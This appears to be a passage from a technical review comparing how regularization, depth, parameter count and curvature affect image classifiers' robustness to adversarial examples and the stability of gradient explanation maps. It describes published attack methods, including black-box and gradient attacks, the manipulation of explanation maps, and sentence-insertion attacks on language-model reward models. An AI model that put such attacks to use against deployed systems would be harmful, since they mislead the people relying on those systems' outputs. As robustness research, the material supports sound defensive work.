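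The nonlinear classifiers also tended to be harder to attack than the linear ones. Simplicity therefore helped when it came from stronger regularization, but not when it came from linearity. Both findings agree with the early experiments of Szegedy and colleagues. But Demontis and colleagues tested only small models and two levels of regularization, so their results don't show at what point more regularization stops helping.

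Weakly regularized models are easier to attack directly. But when the attacker had no access to the target and prepared the adversarial examples on a substitute model, strongly regularized substitutes worked better on average. Their loss changes less when they are retrained on a different sample of the data, so an attack prepared on them depends less on the peculiarities of one training set.

### Accuracy and architecture on ImageNet

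Networks that people use differ in far more than regularization. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), Su, Zhang and colleagues attacked 18 ImageNet networks with between 0.5 and 144 million parameters. They used the same 1,000 images for every network, excluding any that it already misclassified. With full access to the network, they searched for the smallest change to each image that would make the network choose a particular wrong class, picked at random from the other 999.

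The networks with higher accuracy tended to need smaller changes. Su and colleagues fitted a curve to six of them, the ones that offered the best combinations of accuracy and robustness:

smallest change per pixel = 0.062 + 0.029 · ln(1 − accuracy).

By this formula, halving the error rate lowers the smallest successful change by 0.02. The last column below comes from the fitted curve, not the individual measurements.

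| Network | Parameters | Accuracy | Smallest change per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 60 million | 56.9% | 0.038 |
| VGG 19 | 144 million | 71.1% | 0.026 |
| ResNet-v2-152 | 61 million | 77.8% | 0.018 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 56 million | 80.4% | 0.015 |
| NASNet | 89 million | 82.7% | 0.011 |

AlexNet, ResNet-v2-152 and Inception-ResNet-v2 have almost the same number of parameters, but AlexNet withstands changes more than twice as large as the other two do. VGG 19 has far more parameters than any of them, yet the changes it withstands are intermediate in size. Parameter count doesn't explain these differences.

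Accuracy doesn't fully explain the differences in robustness either. The curve describes the best robustness that any of these networks achieved at a given accuracy, so a less accurate network isn't necessarily more robust. A small MobileNet with 1.4 million parameters and 59.1% accuracy would withstand changes of about 0.036 if it lay on the curve, but it was one of the most vulnerable networks in the comparison. Su and colleagues concluded that architecture matters more than size, because networks from the same family had similar robustness at very different sizes.

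The comparison can't show which part of an architecture matters. AlexNet has 8 layers and large filters in its first two layers, while the newer networks are much deeper, have skip connections or branching modules, and were trained differently. Each network was also tested on a different set of images, since the ones it misclassified were left out, but the results were consistent when Su and colleagues used only the 327 images that all 18 networks classified correctly.

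Image size causes a more serious problem for one of their measures. The networks take images of different sizes, so Su and colleagues divided the straight-line distance by the number of pixels. But if every pixel changes by the same amount, the distance grows only with the square root of that number, so dividing by the full number makes networks that take larger images look more fragile than they are. The per-pixel figures in the table don't have this problem, though a higher resolution may still make an attack easier, as the experiments by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggested.

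The same study reports a misleading success rate. In one test, an attack counted as successful only if the wrong class scored at least 40 higher than every other class. Against the MobileNet just mentioned, the success rate was close to zero, although tiny changes to images were enough to make MobileNet misclassify them. The model's scores cover a different range, so a lead of 40 is harder to reach.

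Su and colleagues also tried each network's adversarial examples on the other 17. Those made on the two VGG networks worked best, which they attribute to VGG's simple convolutional design. This resembles the finding of Demontis and colleagues that simpler substitutes are better, but only if "simple" refers to the design, because the VGG networks have the most parameters of the 18.

### Shallow networks for medical images

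The strongest evidence for simple networks comes from medical imaging. Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, trained five networks on chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and scans of the retina. The first two tasks have two classes (pneumonia or normal, melanoma or not) and the third has four. One network, CBR-LargeT, is a plain stack of five convolutional layers. The others are residual networks with 8, 20, 32 and 50 layers.

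Every network was trained ten times on different splits of the data. Average accuracy on clean images was between 95% and 97.5% in every case. The table gives the average accuracy under a 20-step attack with full access to the network, which pushed each image towards the class the network rated least likely. The attack budgets are apparently in units of one brightness level out of 255.

| Network | Chest X-rays, ε = 1 | Skin lesions, ε = 0.1 | Retinal scans, ε = 2 |
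|---|---|---|---|
| CBR-LargeT | 88.4% | 92.6% | 78.4% |
| ResNet-8 | 15.1% | 53.3% | 55.9% |
| ResNet-20 | 7.1% | 38.2% | 35.2% |
| ResNet-32 | 0.4% | 41.8% | 38.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.8% | 43.6% | 36.1% |

These differences are very large for networks that are almost equally accurate on clean images. But Rodriguez and colleagues chose the budgets that produced the largest gap between the most and least robust networks, so it is smaller at other budgets. The budget for skin lesions is also a tenth of one brightness level, too small a change for an ordinary 8-bit image file to store.

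The table shows a contrast between CBR-LargeT and the residual networks, and a smaller one between ResNet-8 and the three deeper ResNets, but no steady decline with depth. ResNet-50 did slightly better than ResNet-20 on skin lesions and retinal scans. Under a one-step attack on the retinal scans, it was also more robust than ResNet-8 (68.7% compared with 63.9%). Accuracy varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of up to 16 points.

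Rodriguez and colleagues call CBR-LargeT the least complex of the five networks, but it may have far more parameters than one of the others. *Transfusion* (Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019), which introduced it, lists it at 8.5 million parameters and ResNet-50 at 23.6 million. The sizes of the other three residual networks are not given, but the standard ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 has only about 0.3 million parameters. If the medical version is similar, CBR-LargeT has roughly 30 times as many. CBR-LargeT also has larger filters (7 × 7 pixels) and no skip connections. Its advantage could come from any of these features, so the experiment is better evidence for shallow, plain networks than for small ones.

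Both attacks follow the network's gradients, which creates another uncertainty. On the chest X-rays, the 20-step attack lowered CBR-LargeT's accuracy only half a point further than the one-step attack did. The network may really be robust at this budget, or its gradients may be a poor guide for an attacker. An attack that doesn't use gradients could have distinguished these explanations, but Rodriguez and colleagues didn't run one.

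Their own explanation is that ResNet-50 has a needlessly complicated boundary, which passes closer to the data. To support this, they used t-SNE to project each network's last-layer features into two dimensions, then drew the boundary there. This method keeps neighbours together but distorts distances, so the plots are weak evidence about margins. They acknowledge that the projection loses information.

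They recommend that medical practitioners who lack the expertise or resources to defend a model choose the smallest one that performs adequately. A smaller model may do almost as well on a medical task, even if it does much worse at recognizing a thousand kinds of object. On photographs of the retina, Raghu and colleagues found that ResNet-50 scored 96.4% on a standard measure of diagnostic performance, the smaller CBR-LargeT 96.2%, and a version with 1.1 million parameters 95.8%. On ImageNet, the correct class was among ResNet-50's top five guesses for 92% of images but among CBR-LargeT's for only 77.5%.

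The advice goes beyond the evidence if "smallest" means the fewest parameters. It is also a second choice after adversarial training, which protected all four residual networks far better than ordinary training did. With adversarial training, the best depth differed between data sets.

### Depth within a family

On ImageNet, greater depth seems to make networks within a family slightly more robust. Su and colleagues found that deeper ResNets, DenseNets and Inception networks withstood somewhat larger changes per pixel than shallower ones. In *From Attack to Defense*, Juraev, Abuhamad and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of depth with black-box attacks on 12 networks: five ResNets with 18 to 152 layers, four VGG networks with 11 to 19, and three DenseNets with 121 to 201. They used 1,000 ImageNet images that every network classified correctly.

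Noise here means 1 minus the structural similarity between an adversarial image and the original, an index that equals 1 for identical images. The noise that attacks needed rose with depth within each family of networks, though less obviously for VGG, where depth varies less. In one example, an airship image needed 8.4% noise against ResNet-18, 16.3% against ResNet-50 and 28.6% against ResNet-152. The attacks also took longer, from 51 seconds for ResNet-18 to 78 for ResNet-152, but part of that increase must come from deep networks taking longer to process each image. In a separate test with a limit of 1,000 queries, an attack that evolves its changes by trial and error succeeded less often against deeper networks.

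Accuracy may partly explain why depth helps here and not on medical images. From ResNet-18 to ResNet-152, the share of ImageNet images with the correct class among the top five guesses rises from 89.1% to 94.1%, so the deeper networks may also classify the test images by a wider margin. On the medical images, extra layers didn't improve accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy was highest for ResNet-50 and lowest for ResNet-152, and Juraev and colleagues found that the benefit of depth disappeared. They too suspect that poor accuracy was responsible. But the benefit remained on CIFAR-10, where all five ResNets were about equally accurate, so accuracy can't be the whole explanation.

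An appeal to accuracy can be consistent with Su and colleagues' finding that the most accurate networks were the least robust, because they compared networks from different families. AlexNet and NASNet, for example, differ in nearly every part of their design. A trend across families can run in the opposite direction to the trend within each one.

Depth and size usually grow together within a family of models, so these comparisons can't separate their effects. For language models, the relation between size and robustness isn't even consistent within a family. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) covers three reward models, which score answers so that other models can learn from the scores. The three have 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and the same developer trained them all on 26 million pairs of answers. Attacks that insert sentences succeeded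 more often as size increased, but the middle-sized model was the most robust overall. Howe and colleagues found a similarly erratic pattern in text classifiers without adversarial training.

### When the attacker runs out of time

Juraev and colleagues also compared eight networks of different designs. The table gives the average noise that three black-box attacks needed on ImageNet, with the networks in order of size.

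| Network | Parameters | SimBA | HopSkipJump | Boundary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShuffleNet V2 | 2.3 million | 0.021 | 0.015 | 0.017 |
| MobileNet V2 | 3.5 million | 0.029 | 0.028 | 0.031 |
| GoogLeNet | 6.6 million | 0.045 | 0.081 | 0.088 |
| DenseNet | 14 or 29 million | 0.036 | 0.081 | 0.091 |
| Xception | 22.9 million | 0.050 | 0.083 | 0.088 |
| Inception V3 | 27.2 million | 0.038 | 0.058 | 0.071 |
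| ResNet-152 | 60.2 million | 0.039 | 0.055 | 0.062 |
| VGG-19 | 143.7 million | 0.035 | 0.024 | 0.027 |

(The size of the DenseNet is uncertain because Juraev and colleagues call it DenseNet-169 in one place and DenseNet-161 in another.)

Under HopSkipJump, the smallest and largest networks were the two easiest to attack. The hardest was Xception, which has about a sixth as many parameters as VGG-19. The standard deviations across images were about as large as the averages or larger, but with 1,000 images the averages are precise enough to distinguish 0.015 from 0.083.

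Juraev and colleagues sorted the networks into light, middle and heavy groups and found the middle group the most robust. The grouping makes the pattern look tidier than it is. They classed DenseNet, with 14 million parameters, as heavy, although two of the three networks in the middle group have more. Their more cautious conclusion, that parameter count doesn't predict robustness across designs, fits their results better.

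These figures also don't measure the margin. HopSkipJump and the boundary attack use only the predicted class. Both start from a heavily altered image that the network already misclassifies and move it step by step towards the original, keeping it misclassified. Juraev and colleagues stopped HopSkipJump after 20 iterations and the boundary attack after 1,000. The remaining noise depends partly on how close the boundary is and partly on how quickly the attack was approaching it.

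Some attacks in the table were far from finished. HopSkipJump needed less noise on average than the boundary attack against every network, so the boundary attack's figures all overestimate the smallest possible change. SimBA, which uses the network's output probabilities, needed less than half as much noise as HopSkipJump against DenseNet. Taking the lowest of the three averages for each network narrows the range from 0.015–0.083 to 0.015–0.050. Xception is still the hardest to attack and ShuffleNet the easiest, but DenseNet falls from joint second to fifth. A network can thus look robust because one attack makes slow progress against it.

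The results help in judging the threat from an attacker who pays for every query, because slow progress is an obstacle to such an attacker. They can't settle a disagreement with white-box experiments such as those on medical images. The ranking also depends on the data. Under HopSkipJump and the boundary attack, the light networks needed more noise than the others on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whereas on ImageNet they needed less.

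### Counting effective dimensions instead of parameters

Perhaps parameter count is a poor predictor because it measures the wrong kind of complexity. Effective dimensionality, defined in the first section, is roughly the number of parameters that the data has determined, so it depends on the data and the outcome of training as well as the model's design.

Khachaturov and Mullins compared it with parameter count as a predictor of robustness. They tested ResNet, ShuffleNet and YOLO classifiers on ImageNet and five families of networks on the two CIFAR data sets, with three or four sizes per family. They attacked each network at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 and divided its accuracy under attack by its clean accuracy. This ratio is 1 minus the attack success rate, by the identity in the first section, so higher clean accuracy alone does not raise it.

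Within families, networks with more parameters tended to be more robust, though sometimes only marginally and not in every family. Between families, parameter count and robustness were only weakly related. This agrees with the results of Su and colleagues and of Juraev and colleagues. Effective dimensionality predicted robustness better, since networks with lower values generally kept more of their accuracy under attack, both within and across families. The ResNets on ImageNet and the VGG networks on CIFAR were exceptions. Among some of the VGG networks, robustness to the multi-step attack rose with effective dimensionality.

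The relation also held among networks with different kinds of adversarial training, where a value 10 lower was associated with relative accuracy about 5.5 points higher. Khachaturov and Mullins excluded outliers, mostly poorly trained models, before fitting that line.

One reason for caution about the correlation is that, for AutoAttack, Khachaturov and Mullins counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the network's top five. This is lenient, especially on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, and an attack designed to change the top answer may still leave the right class in the top five.

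Confidence could also produce part of the correlation. With the usual loss, the second derivatives that determine effective dimensionality become small when a network gives almost all its probability to the correct class. The gradients that the multi-step attack follows also become small, so the attack may fail even if an adversarial example is close by. A very confident network could therefore have a low effective dimensionality and appear robust. The correlation also appears with AutoAttack, which is less prone to this failure, so confidence is unlikely to explain all of it.

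Effective dimensionality may still help someone choose between trained models. But it is only known after training, so a designer can't use it to decide how large a network to build.

### Very large models under masks, corruptions and changes of style

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, found a much stronger effect of size. They tested 36 existing image models with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters and training sets of 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Each model classified ImageNet photographs altered in six ways: random shifts of colour and brightness, two types of semi-transparent geometric mask, manipulated objects, corruptions such as noise and blur, and changes of artistic style.

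They averaged the attack success rate over the six kinds and fitted a line for each measure of scale. Every tenfold increase in parameters went with a fall of 13.4 percentage points, and every tenfold increase in training images with a fall of 3.2 points. But developers usually train larger models on more images, and in this sample the two had a correlation of 0.59. Each line therefore includes some of the other's effect. To separate them, Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both at once:

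success rate (in %) = 137.67 − 12.53 · log₁₀(parameters) − 0.46 · log₁₀(training images).

When the number of training images is held constant, a tenfold increase in parameters is associated with an attack success rate 12.5 points lower. A tenfold increase in images is associated with a drop of only half a point when the number of parameters is held constant. Most of the apparent benefit of more data in the simpler fit therefore came from the larger models that are usually trained on it.

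The formula leaves out design, training method and data quality, which matter a lot. It predicts a success rate of about 20% for DINOv2-G, a model with 1.14 billion parameters trained on 142 million carefully selected images, but the measured rate was 10.3%. For Swinv2-L, with 198 million parameters, it predicts about 30%, but the measured rate was 16.8%. SigLIP models did slightly worse than DINOv2-G despite being trained on about 155 times as many images. If developers of larger models also tend to select their data more carefully or use better training methods, the formula overstates the benefit of size.

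The success rates are partly estimates. The artistic images have no unaltered originals, so Zimmerli and colleagues compared accuracy on them with accuracy on similar ordinary photographs. When they checked this method on attacks that did have originals, it underestimated the success rate by about 3 points on average. Some of the models may also have been trained on many drawings and paintings, which would make the changes of style a weaker test for them.

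The larger limitation is that nobody searched for the change that would do the most damage to each model. A mask or a blur can alter an image far more than the attacks in the earlier comparisons, but it is the same for every model and isn't aimed at any model's weaknesses. An untargeted change can move a model's scores far less than a targeted one of the same size, as in the linear example of the first section. A model can therefore withstand most disturbances it is likely to meet and still be easy to attack. Zimmerli and colleagues call for gradient-based tests to check whether their trends hold.

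There is already a partial answer for DINOv2, the family with the lowest success rates in their comparison. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) attacked it with full access to the model and changes of at most 3/255 per pixel value. The small version's accuracy on a classification task fell from 94.9% to zero. On an image-retrieval task, the small, base and large versions all scored below 1.6% under attack, although the large one has 13 times as many parameters as the small one. The large version might still withstand slightly bigger changes than the small one, but because all three failed almost completely at this budget, only a test at smaller budgets could show it.

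## Why explanations can be changed: gradients, curvature and depth

Attacks on labels and attacks on explanation maps depend on different kinds of complexity. An attacker has to change the network's scores to change a label, but changing an explanation map while keeping the label requires changing the gradient of the scores and leaving the scores nearly the same.

### Slope for labels, curvature for maps

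Let S(x) be the score of the predicted class and δ a small change to the input. The score then changes by about

S(x + δ) − S(x) ≈ ∇S(x) · δ,

so a label attack depends first on the size of the gradient. The gradient map changes by about

∇S(x + δ) − ∇S(x) ≈ Hδ,

where H is the Hessian of S with respect to the input. If ‖H‖ is the largest curvature in any direction, a small change δ can move the map by at most about ‖H‖ · ‖δ‖. The steepness of the score does not enter.

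For the linear classifier in the first section, H is zero everywhere, so the gradient map stays fixed even though the label is easy to flip.

Other maps of the same classifier do change. One common method multiplies each input by its gradient, which for a linear model gives that input's exact contribution to the score. When an input rises by 1%, from 0.5 to 0.505, its entry in this map also changes by 1%. The map therefore changes about as much as the picture, so an attacker could not visibly alter the map without visibly altering the picture.

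### High-dimensional inputs

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, used the Hessian to explain why their attacks on maps worked. The simplest model they considered applies one curved function g to a weighted sum, so that S(x) = g(w · x). Its gradient is g′(w · x) times w, and a small change δ alters every entry of the map by the same relative amount:

(w · δ) · g″(w · x) / g′(w · x).

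If the attacker shifts each of d inputs by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, w · δ equals ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. If the weights are equal in size and w has Euclidean length 1, this is ε√d. The effect on the map therefore grows with the number of inputs, as does the effect on labels.

This model is less vulnerable than the formula suggests. Every entry changes by the same factor, so the map only becomes brighter or dimmer. Ghorbani and colleagues divide each map by its total, which undoes the change. *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) counts a map as stable if it is only multiplied by a positive factor, and by that definition this model is perfectly stable whenever g is increasing. An attacker can change which pixels appear to matter only if the network's units respond to different directions, so that the balance between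 them can shift.

Real networks have many such units. Ghorbani and colleagues attacked SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, on 512 correctly classified ImageNet images, changing pixels by up to 8 brightness levels. Even after random changes of this size, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels were still in the top 1,000, and the attacks changed the maps considerably more. The labels stayed the same. The results held for three kinds of map: the plain gradient; DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference image; and integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a line from a reference image to the input. Integrated gradients was the hardest to attack.

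Maps for CIFAR-10 images were more robust than maps for the much larger ImageNet images, as the argument about dimension predicts. But the two data sets were tested on different networks, and the comparison of top pixels also favours CIFAR-10. By chance alone, the top 100 of 1,024 pixels would overlap by about 10%, while the top 1,000 of roughly 50,000 would overlap by only about 2%.

In the model with a single curved function, the input change that alters the map most also alters the score most. Ghorbani and colleagues compared the two directions in a deeper network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and describe them as orthogonal. Random directions in 3,072 dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway, so this mainly shows that the two are unrelated. An attacker can therefore rotate the gradient without changing the score much.

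Ghorbani and colleagues stress that the map is correct both before and after the attack, because it measures the network's sensitivity, which differs between the two inputs. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) takes a similar view of the grainy look of gradient maps. It attributes the graininess to the network's architecture, linking fine detail in the gradient to the sharpness of the function the network computes.

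### Counting units in a network with one hidden layer

A ReLU network is awkward for this analysis because its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the creases, where it does not exist. Researchers therefore often replace ReLU with softplus,

s(z) = ln(1 + e^(βz)) / β,

which rounds off the corner. The larger β is, the sharper the bend and the closer the function is to ReLU. Its second derivative is largest at z = 0, where it equals β/4.

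Take a network with m hidden units, input weights wᵢ and output weights vᵢ:

f(x) = Σ vᵢ · s(wᵢ · x).

Differentiating twice gives

H = Σ vᵢ · s″(wᵢ · x) · wᵢwᵢᵀ.

The matrix wᵢwᵢᵀ has norm ‖wᵢ‖², so

‖H‖ ≤ (β/4) · Σ |vᵢ| · ‖wᵢ‖².

Suppose every wᵢ has length 1. If each output weight has size 1/m, the m terms add up to 1 and the bound is β/4 for any number of units. If each has size 1/√m, the terms add up to √m and the bound is β√m/4. With β = 10, the first bound is 2.5 for both 100 and 10,000 units, while the second rises from 25 to 250. So the number of units affects the bound only through the scale of the weights.

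Even the growth with √m is a worst case, because it requires all the units to bend at the same input, in the same direction and with the same sign. If the output weights have random signs, most of the terms cancel, and along any fixed direction m terms of size 1/√m typically add up to about 1, however large m is. An untrained network with weights on this scale therefore need not become more curved as it gets wider, although training could align the units.

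The scale of the scores matters here too. Multiplying every output weight by √m turns the first network into the second, and multiplies the gradient and the Hessian by the same factor. Rescaling the maps to a fixed total, as most software does before displaying them, removes this factor, so both networks produce the same maps. How easily rescaled maps can be changed depends on the curvature relative to the length of the gradient. Doubling the input weights raises this ratio, since it doubles the bound on the gradient, Σ |vᵢ| · ‖wᵢ‖, and quadruples the bound on the Hessian.

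### A geometric bound

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, took pairs of ImageNet images and changed the first almost invisibly until its explanation map resembled that of the second. In one example, the network still classified a picture of a dog as before, but the map traced the outline of a cat. The attack worked on the VGG-16 network for six explanation methods, with 100 images each. The vector of class probabilities typically changed by only about 0.001. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of explanation methods, describes such manipulation as well documented.

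Inputs with the same score form a surface, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to it. An attacker who keeps the score constant moves along this surface, and the explanation map changes as the gradient's direction changes. The same step turns the gradient more where the surface curves more sharply. For example, a step of 0.1 along a circle turns the perpendicular by about 6 degrees if the radius is 1, and by about 57 degrees if the radius is 0.1.

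For a softplus network, with h(x) as the gradient scaled to length 1, they proved that

‖h(p) − h(q)‖ ≤ |λ| · D(p, q) ≤ β · C · D(p, q)

for nearby points p and q on the surface. Here λ is the largest curvature of the surface and D(p, q) is the length of the shortest path between the points along it. The constant C comes from a bound on the Hessian divided by the smallest gradient length in the neighbourhood, so it reflects the same ratio of curvature to slope as before. The path can also be much longer than the straight line between p and q. On a winding surface, two almost identical images can therefore have very different maps.

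This is an upper bound, so a network with high curvature is not necessarily easy to attack. But lowering β lowers the bound, which suggests a remedy. Dombrowski and colleagues kept the trained ReLU network unchanged and used softplus, with β around 1, only to compute the map. The map of a manipulated image was then close to the original map. Attacks that directly targeted the smoothed map were still less successful than attacks on the unsmoothed one.

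SmoothGrad, a popular older method, averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that for a single ReLU unit, SmoothGrad and softplus smoothing are equivalent if the noise has a suitable distribution. The two methods also gave similar protection in the experiments. Softplus needs one pass through the network, while SmoothGrad usually needs 10 to 50. With either method, the map no longer describes the exact function that makes the predictions.

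### Adding layers

In a second paper, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, changed the training instead. They first bounded the Hessian of a fully connected network with L layers. Write ‖W‖ for the square root of the sum of a layer's squared weights, which is the quantity that weight decay reduces. For softplus, the bound is

‖H‖ ≤ (β/4) · Σₖ ( ‖W₁‖² ⋯ ‖Wₖ‖² · ‖Wₖ₊₁‖ ⋯ ‖W_L‖ ),

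with k running from 1 to L. Each term covers the bending in one layer. The layers up to and including k count twice because they affect both where the bend occurs and how strongly the input reaches it.

If every layer has the same norm w, the terms are powers of w and the sum is easy to compute. In units of β/4, the bound is:

| Layers | w = 0.5 | w = 1 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 2 | 24 |
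| 5 | 0.03 | 5 | 1,984 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 10 | 2.1 million |

Depth can thus raise the bound enormously, raise it slightly, or lower it. Part of this effect again comes only from the scale of the scores. Dividing the bound by wᴸ, the corresponding bound on the gradient, removes that scale and gives about 1, 10 and 2,046 for the ten-layer networks. Relative to the gradient, extra layers raise the bound little when the weights are small and a great deal when they are large.

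The bound is far too loose to predict the curvature of a real network. One network in the experiments had six layers of weights with an average norm of 30. If each layer had exactly that norm, the bound on the Hessian norm would be about 10¹⁸, but the measured average was 504.

For ReLU networks, Dombrowski and colleagues derived a bound from the weight norms and the number of creases that the attacker's path crosses. Smaller weights lower this bound, so weight decay should help these networks too.

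### What reducing curvature achieves

Dombrowski and colleagues then trained one convolutional architecture on CIFAR-10 with different combinations of weight decay, softplus and a penalty on the Hessian itself. They added random noise to the test images, with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the input range, and measured the correlation between the gradient maps before and after. A selection of their networks:

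| Weight decay | Activation | Curvature penalty | Accuracy | Correlation of maps | Hessian norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | ReLU | None | 85.8% | 0.32 | – |
| 0.0005 | ReLU | None | 88.6% | 0.45 | – |
| 0.005 | ReLU | None | 86.1% | 0.62 | – |
| None | Softplus, β = 10 | None | 85.6% | 0.34 | 504 |
| None | Softplus, β = 1 | None | 85.6% | 0.61 | 59 |
| 0.005 | Softplus, β = 10 | None | 86.1% | 0.64 | 9.5 |
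| None | Softplus, β = 10 | 10⁻⁵ | 85.6% | 0.84 | 8.5 |
| 0.0005 | Softplus, β = 10 | 10⁻⁶ | 88.2% | 0.73 | 17.7 |

These networks all have the same number of parameters. At almost the same accuracy, the correlation ranges from 0.32 to 0.84, so parameter count does not determine how stable a gradient map is. Stronger settings made the maps more stable but lowered accuracy. With the strongest curvature penalty and no weight decay, the β = 10 network reached a correlation of 0.94 and an accuracy of 80.1%.

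The Hessian norm alone does not determine stability either. Two of the networks have similar norms, 9.5 and 8.5, but their correlations are 0.64 and 0.84. This is probably because weight decay flattens the whole function, including its slope, whereas the penalty targets curvature. Correlation ignores the overall scale of a map, so reducing curvature helps less when the gradient also shrinks.

Other kinds of map also became more stable. With all three measures combined, the correlation for integrated gradients rose from 0.53 to 0.82. The correlation for layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a prediction's relevance backwards through the network, rose from 0.91 to 0.98.

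The main weakness of these experiments is that they used random noise and not attacks. Random noise tests the curvature averaged over all directions, while an attacker can use the direction where it is greatest. On CIFAR-10, the best step moves the map about 55 times as far as a typical random step of the same length if all the curvature lies in one direction, and equally far if the curvature is spread evenly. The penalty limits the curvature in every direction, so it should also hinder an attacker, but the correlations in the table don't show by how much.

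### Shattered gradients

Depth can also disrupt gradients in a way that a bound on norms does not capture. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied this in networks with random initial weights to understand why very deep networks are hard to train. The same calculation applies to gradient maps.

The gradient of a ReLU network is a sum over paths from input to output, and a path contributes only if every unit on it is active. With random weights, different paths are uncorrelated, so the correlation between the gradients at two inputs equals the fraction of active paths they share. Suppose each input activates half of the units in every layer, and half of those units are also active for the other input. Over L layers, the shared fraction of paths falls to 1/2ᴸ.

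A residual network adds each layer's input to its output through a skip connection, which works the same way for every input. Each layer then doubles the variance of the gradient and multiplies the covariance by 3/2, so the correlation falls only to 3/4 of its previous value.

| Layers | Plain network | Residual network |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.06 |
| 24 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.001 |
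| 50 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |

Practical residual networks also use batch normalization, which rescales the values inside the network to a standard range and makes the correlation decay much more slowly. If a factor r scales down what each layer adds, the correlation in a network of L layers falls roughly as 1/(r√L). For 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues calculate a correlation of 0.1 with r = 1 (no scaling) and 0.7 with r = 0.1.

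They also plotted the gradients of networks with a single input and 200 units per layer. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually with the input, like a random walk. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, with unrelated values at the 256 points they tried. A 50-layer residual network was in between. Convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 showed the same contrast.

The theorems cover only untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. If a trained network did behave like this, its gradient map at one image would not help predict its map at the next. The theorems also assume that the two inputs share only half of their active units, which is realistic for two unrelated images but not for an image and a barely altered copy. If the copy keeps 99% of the active units in every layer, the same path-counting argument gives a correlation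 of 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, after 50 layers. At 90%, the correlation is 0.005. Depth therefore magnifies the effect of small differences in which units are active, and how much this helps an attacker depends on how many units a small change to the image can switch on or off.

### Larger regions with a constant gradient

The creases of a ReLU network divide its input space into regions, and the gradient map is constant within each region. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, calculated how far an input is from the edge of its region. If z is the input to a hidden unit before the ReLU, the distance to that unit's crease is |z| / ‖∇z‖. The smallest such distance over all units is the radius within which the map is guaranteed to stay constant.

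In a four-layer network trained in the ordinary way on MNIST, the median radius was 0.0006. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing one pixel by one brightness level is a step of 0.004, which can be enough to leave the region. Lee and colleagues added a penalty that pushes creases away from the training images, which raised the median radius to 0.0092 and left accuracy at 98%.

The gain was modest on a larger network, an 18-layer residual network trained on Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 256 classes. The largest change in the gradient found within a small neighbourhood was measured for each test image. The penalty reduced the median of these values by only about 6%, although the highest value fell by 29%.

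An input can cross many creases without its map changing much, so small regions are not necessarily a problem. In a two-layer ReLU network with m hidden units, crossing the crease of unit i changes the gradient by vᵢwᵢ. If the input weights have unit length and the output weights have size 1/m, each jump has length 1/m. A wider network then has more creases, but each one changes the gradient less. Lee and colleagues attribute unstable gradients to overparameterization, but their experiments vary the training rather than the size of the network, so they don't test this.

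### Whether one defence protects both

Stable labels do not guarantee stable maps. Consider a score with two inputs,

S(x₁, x₂) = 0.1x₁ + 0.001 · sin(100x₂).

This function is never steeper than 0.15, so small changes to the inputs hardly move the score. At x₂ = 0, both inputs have a gradient of 0.1 and look equally important. When x₂ rises to 0.016, the score goes up by only 0.001, but the gradient for x₂ drops to almost zero, so the second input seems not to matter. With the linear classifier, small changes can move the score a lot without changing the gradient.

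Some defences can nevertheless help with both. If ℓ is the loss as a function of the score, the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input are

ℓ″ · ∇S∇Sᵀ + ℓ′ · H.

The first part of the sum depends on the slope, which matters for labels, and the second depends on the curvature of the score, which matters for gradient maps. Training that keeps the sum small can limit both slope and curvature. Dombrowski and colleagues note that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already proposed a related curvature penalty to protect labels.

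*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) uses the same decomposition to argue that ordinary training can reduce curvature without any penalty. Gradient descent with step size η becomes unstable where the loss's curvature with respect to the parameters exceeds about 2/η, so larger steps steer training towards flatter regions. The paper combines this with an earlier theorem that curvature with respect to the parameters limits curvature with respect to the input, as long as the first layer's weights are not all zero.

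Lee and colleagues suggest that adversarial training for labels might also stabilize maps indirectly, but they did not test this. Tang and colleagues tested the reverse, whether stabilizing the maps makes the labels easier to protect. Their method moves training images at right angles to the gradient and trains the network to keep its prediction there. If the score does not change in any of those directions, the gradient cannot rotate. They attacked the maps on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, with changes of up to 0.08 per pixel. The rank correlation between the maps before and after the attack was 0.69 with their method and 0.54 for a softplus network without it.

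They then adversarially trained the same networks to protect their labels and attacked the labels again. The longer they had stabilized the maps beforehand, the fewer labels the attacks changed. They explain that the gradient map of an image is, up to a constant factor, the direction of the simplest label attack. If the map rotates easily, this direction changes from one input to the next, so training against one adversarial example does not protect against the others.

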